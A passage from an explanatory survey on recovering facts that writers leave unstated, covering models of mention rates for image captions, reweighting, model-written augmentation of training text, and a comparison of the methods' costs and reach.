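Here y records whether the person mentions the thing, z records whether it is present, and the sum covers both values of z. The classifier v estimates what is in the picture, and r estimates what people would say about it. If people never mention absent things, the equation reduces to p × m for a single picture.

Misra and colleagues trained both parts on captions alone, so the earlier difficulty applies here too. A 90 percent chance that a banana is yellow with a 5 percent mention rate predicts the same captions as a 4.5 percent chance with a 100 percent mention rate. To address this, they started by assuming that people mention everything present and nothing else, and kept r fixed for the first two passes through the data. During those passes, v presumably began to learn what things look like, but this doesn't guarantee that training will end with the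 right split.

On 73 kinds of object with independent labels, v had an average precision of 66.8 out of 100, compared with 63.7 for an ordinary classifier trained on captions. A classifier trained on the true labels reached 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap. One mention rate per word isn't enough, because people mention a hat on a cat more readily than a hat on a person. A single rate for "hat", like the single rate for "yellow" in the banana example, can't capture that difference. At predicting caption words, the ordinary classifier scored 34.0. The method scored 34.3 when r was fixed for each word and 36.3 when r could vary with the picture.

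### Changing the training data

A developer can apply the same correction during training by reweighting the examples, so that each mention of a yellow banana counts 12 times as much as a mention of a green one. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), which deals with misleading correlations in image classifiers, warns that training can become unstable when a few examples get very large weights. It recommends generating new examples for the underrepresented groups as a more robust alternative. Reweighting also gives more weight to anything unusual about the occasions writers did mention, such as a payment that came up only because the card was declined.

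Language models have made adding new text, known as augmentation, much cheaper. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer train of thought. They cut each document into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning that each piece left out. A small model trained on the pages with these additions solved 25.4 percent of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 5.7 percent when trained on the same amount of original text.

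Much of that gain may come from clearer writing. A model trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages scored 19.4 percent, so adding the missing thoughts accounted for about six points of the gain. In another experiment, the small model wrote its own additions and improved over at least three rounds, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on a stronger model's knowledge. But a better mathematics score doesn't show that a model has learned more about everyday subjects such as restaurants or baths.

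Several projects have since used similar methods. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) adds the facts that scientific and legal texts presuppose. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) asks a model for the unstated background of web documents, and *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) inserts new thoughts while keeping all the original words. Kamath and colleagues propose using software to find gaps in captions and a model to fill them, though they expect people with good instructions to write more natural ones.

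Gains in small trials may not carry over to larger ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding rewritten factual pages to the training data raised a score on factual questions by about six points in a short run. In longer runs with many more documents, the expected gains did not appear, and scores were sometimes lower than in the short runs. One possible reason is that the extra documents made each useful fact a smaller share of the total. These were mainly encyclopedia facts, which writers at least state somewhere.

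Adding more typical facts could also worsen models' overreliance on what is normal, which already led some to count two legs on a three-legged chicken. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) therefore adds written questions in which the evidence contradicts a strong expectation. Its examples cover 28 categories, grouped under headings such as appearance, physical relations and social roles. A developer who adds typical facts, such as that chickens have two legs, may also need to add exceptions.

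### Cost and reach

The methods differ most in what someone has to supply and in which facts they can recover.

| Method | What it needs | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect sentences | A few handwritten patterns and a lot of checking | Norms that someone has presupposed or seen broken |
| Verbs | Thousands of human judgments | Which of two things is bigger, heavier or faster |
| Children's books | Text that is in short supply | Simple properties of familiar things |
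| Scripts | Dozens of stories or lists for each activity | Steps that at least some writers mentioned |
| Models of omission | Outside evidence or an assumption about writers | Facts with some mentions, or ones that a rule implies |
| Model-written additions | A language model to process the whole corpus | Facts that the language model has already learned |

Searching for patterns is the cheapest way to collect varied facts from a very large corpus, but the output needs checking. Scripts are better for a few well-defined activities, because each activity needs its own stories and covering thousands would be expensive. Dividing by mention rates suits things that people can count in photographs or official records, such as colors and crashes. Only this method directly estimates how common something is.

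Most methods for recovering unstated facts would have trouble recovering the step of unfastening a seat belt. None of InScript's 86 flight stories mentions it, so a script built from those stories wouldn't contain it, and a method that corrects counts would have no count to correct. A search for indirect evidence might find a complaint about a buckle that wouldn't open, and a language model asked to spell out every step would probably include it.

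When the list of facts is short, asking people is often simpler than recovering the answers from text. ATOMIC and GLUCOSE asked people about events. Forbes and Choi had to collect human judgments of all 3,656 object pairs to test their method, so they already had better answers for those pairs than their program could produce. Their method is worth using only for the many pairs that nobody has time to ask about.
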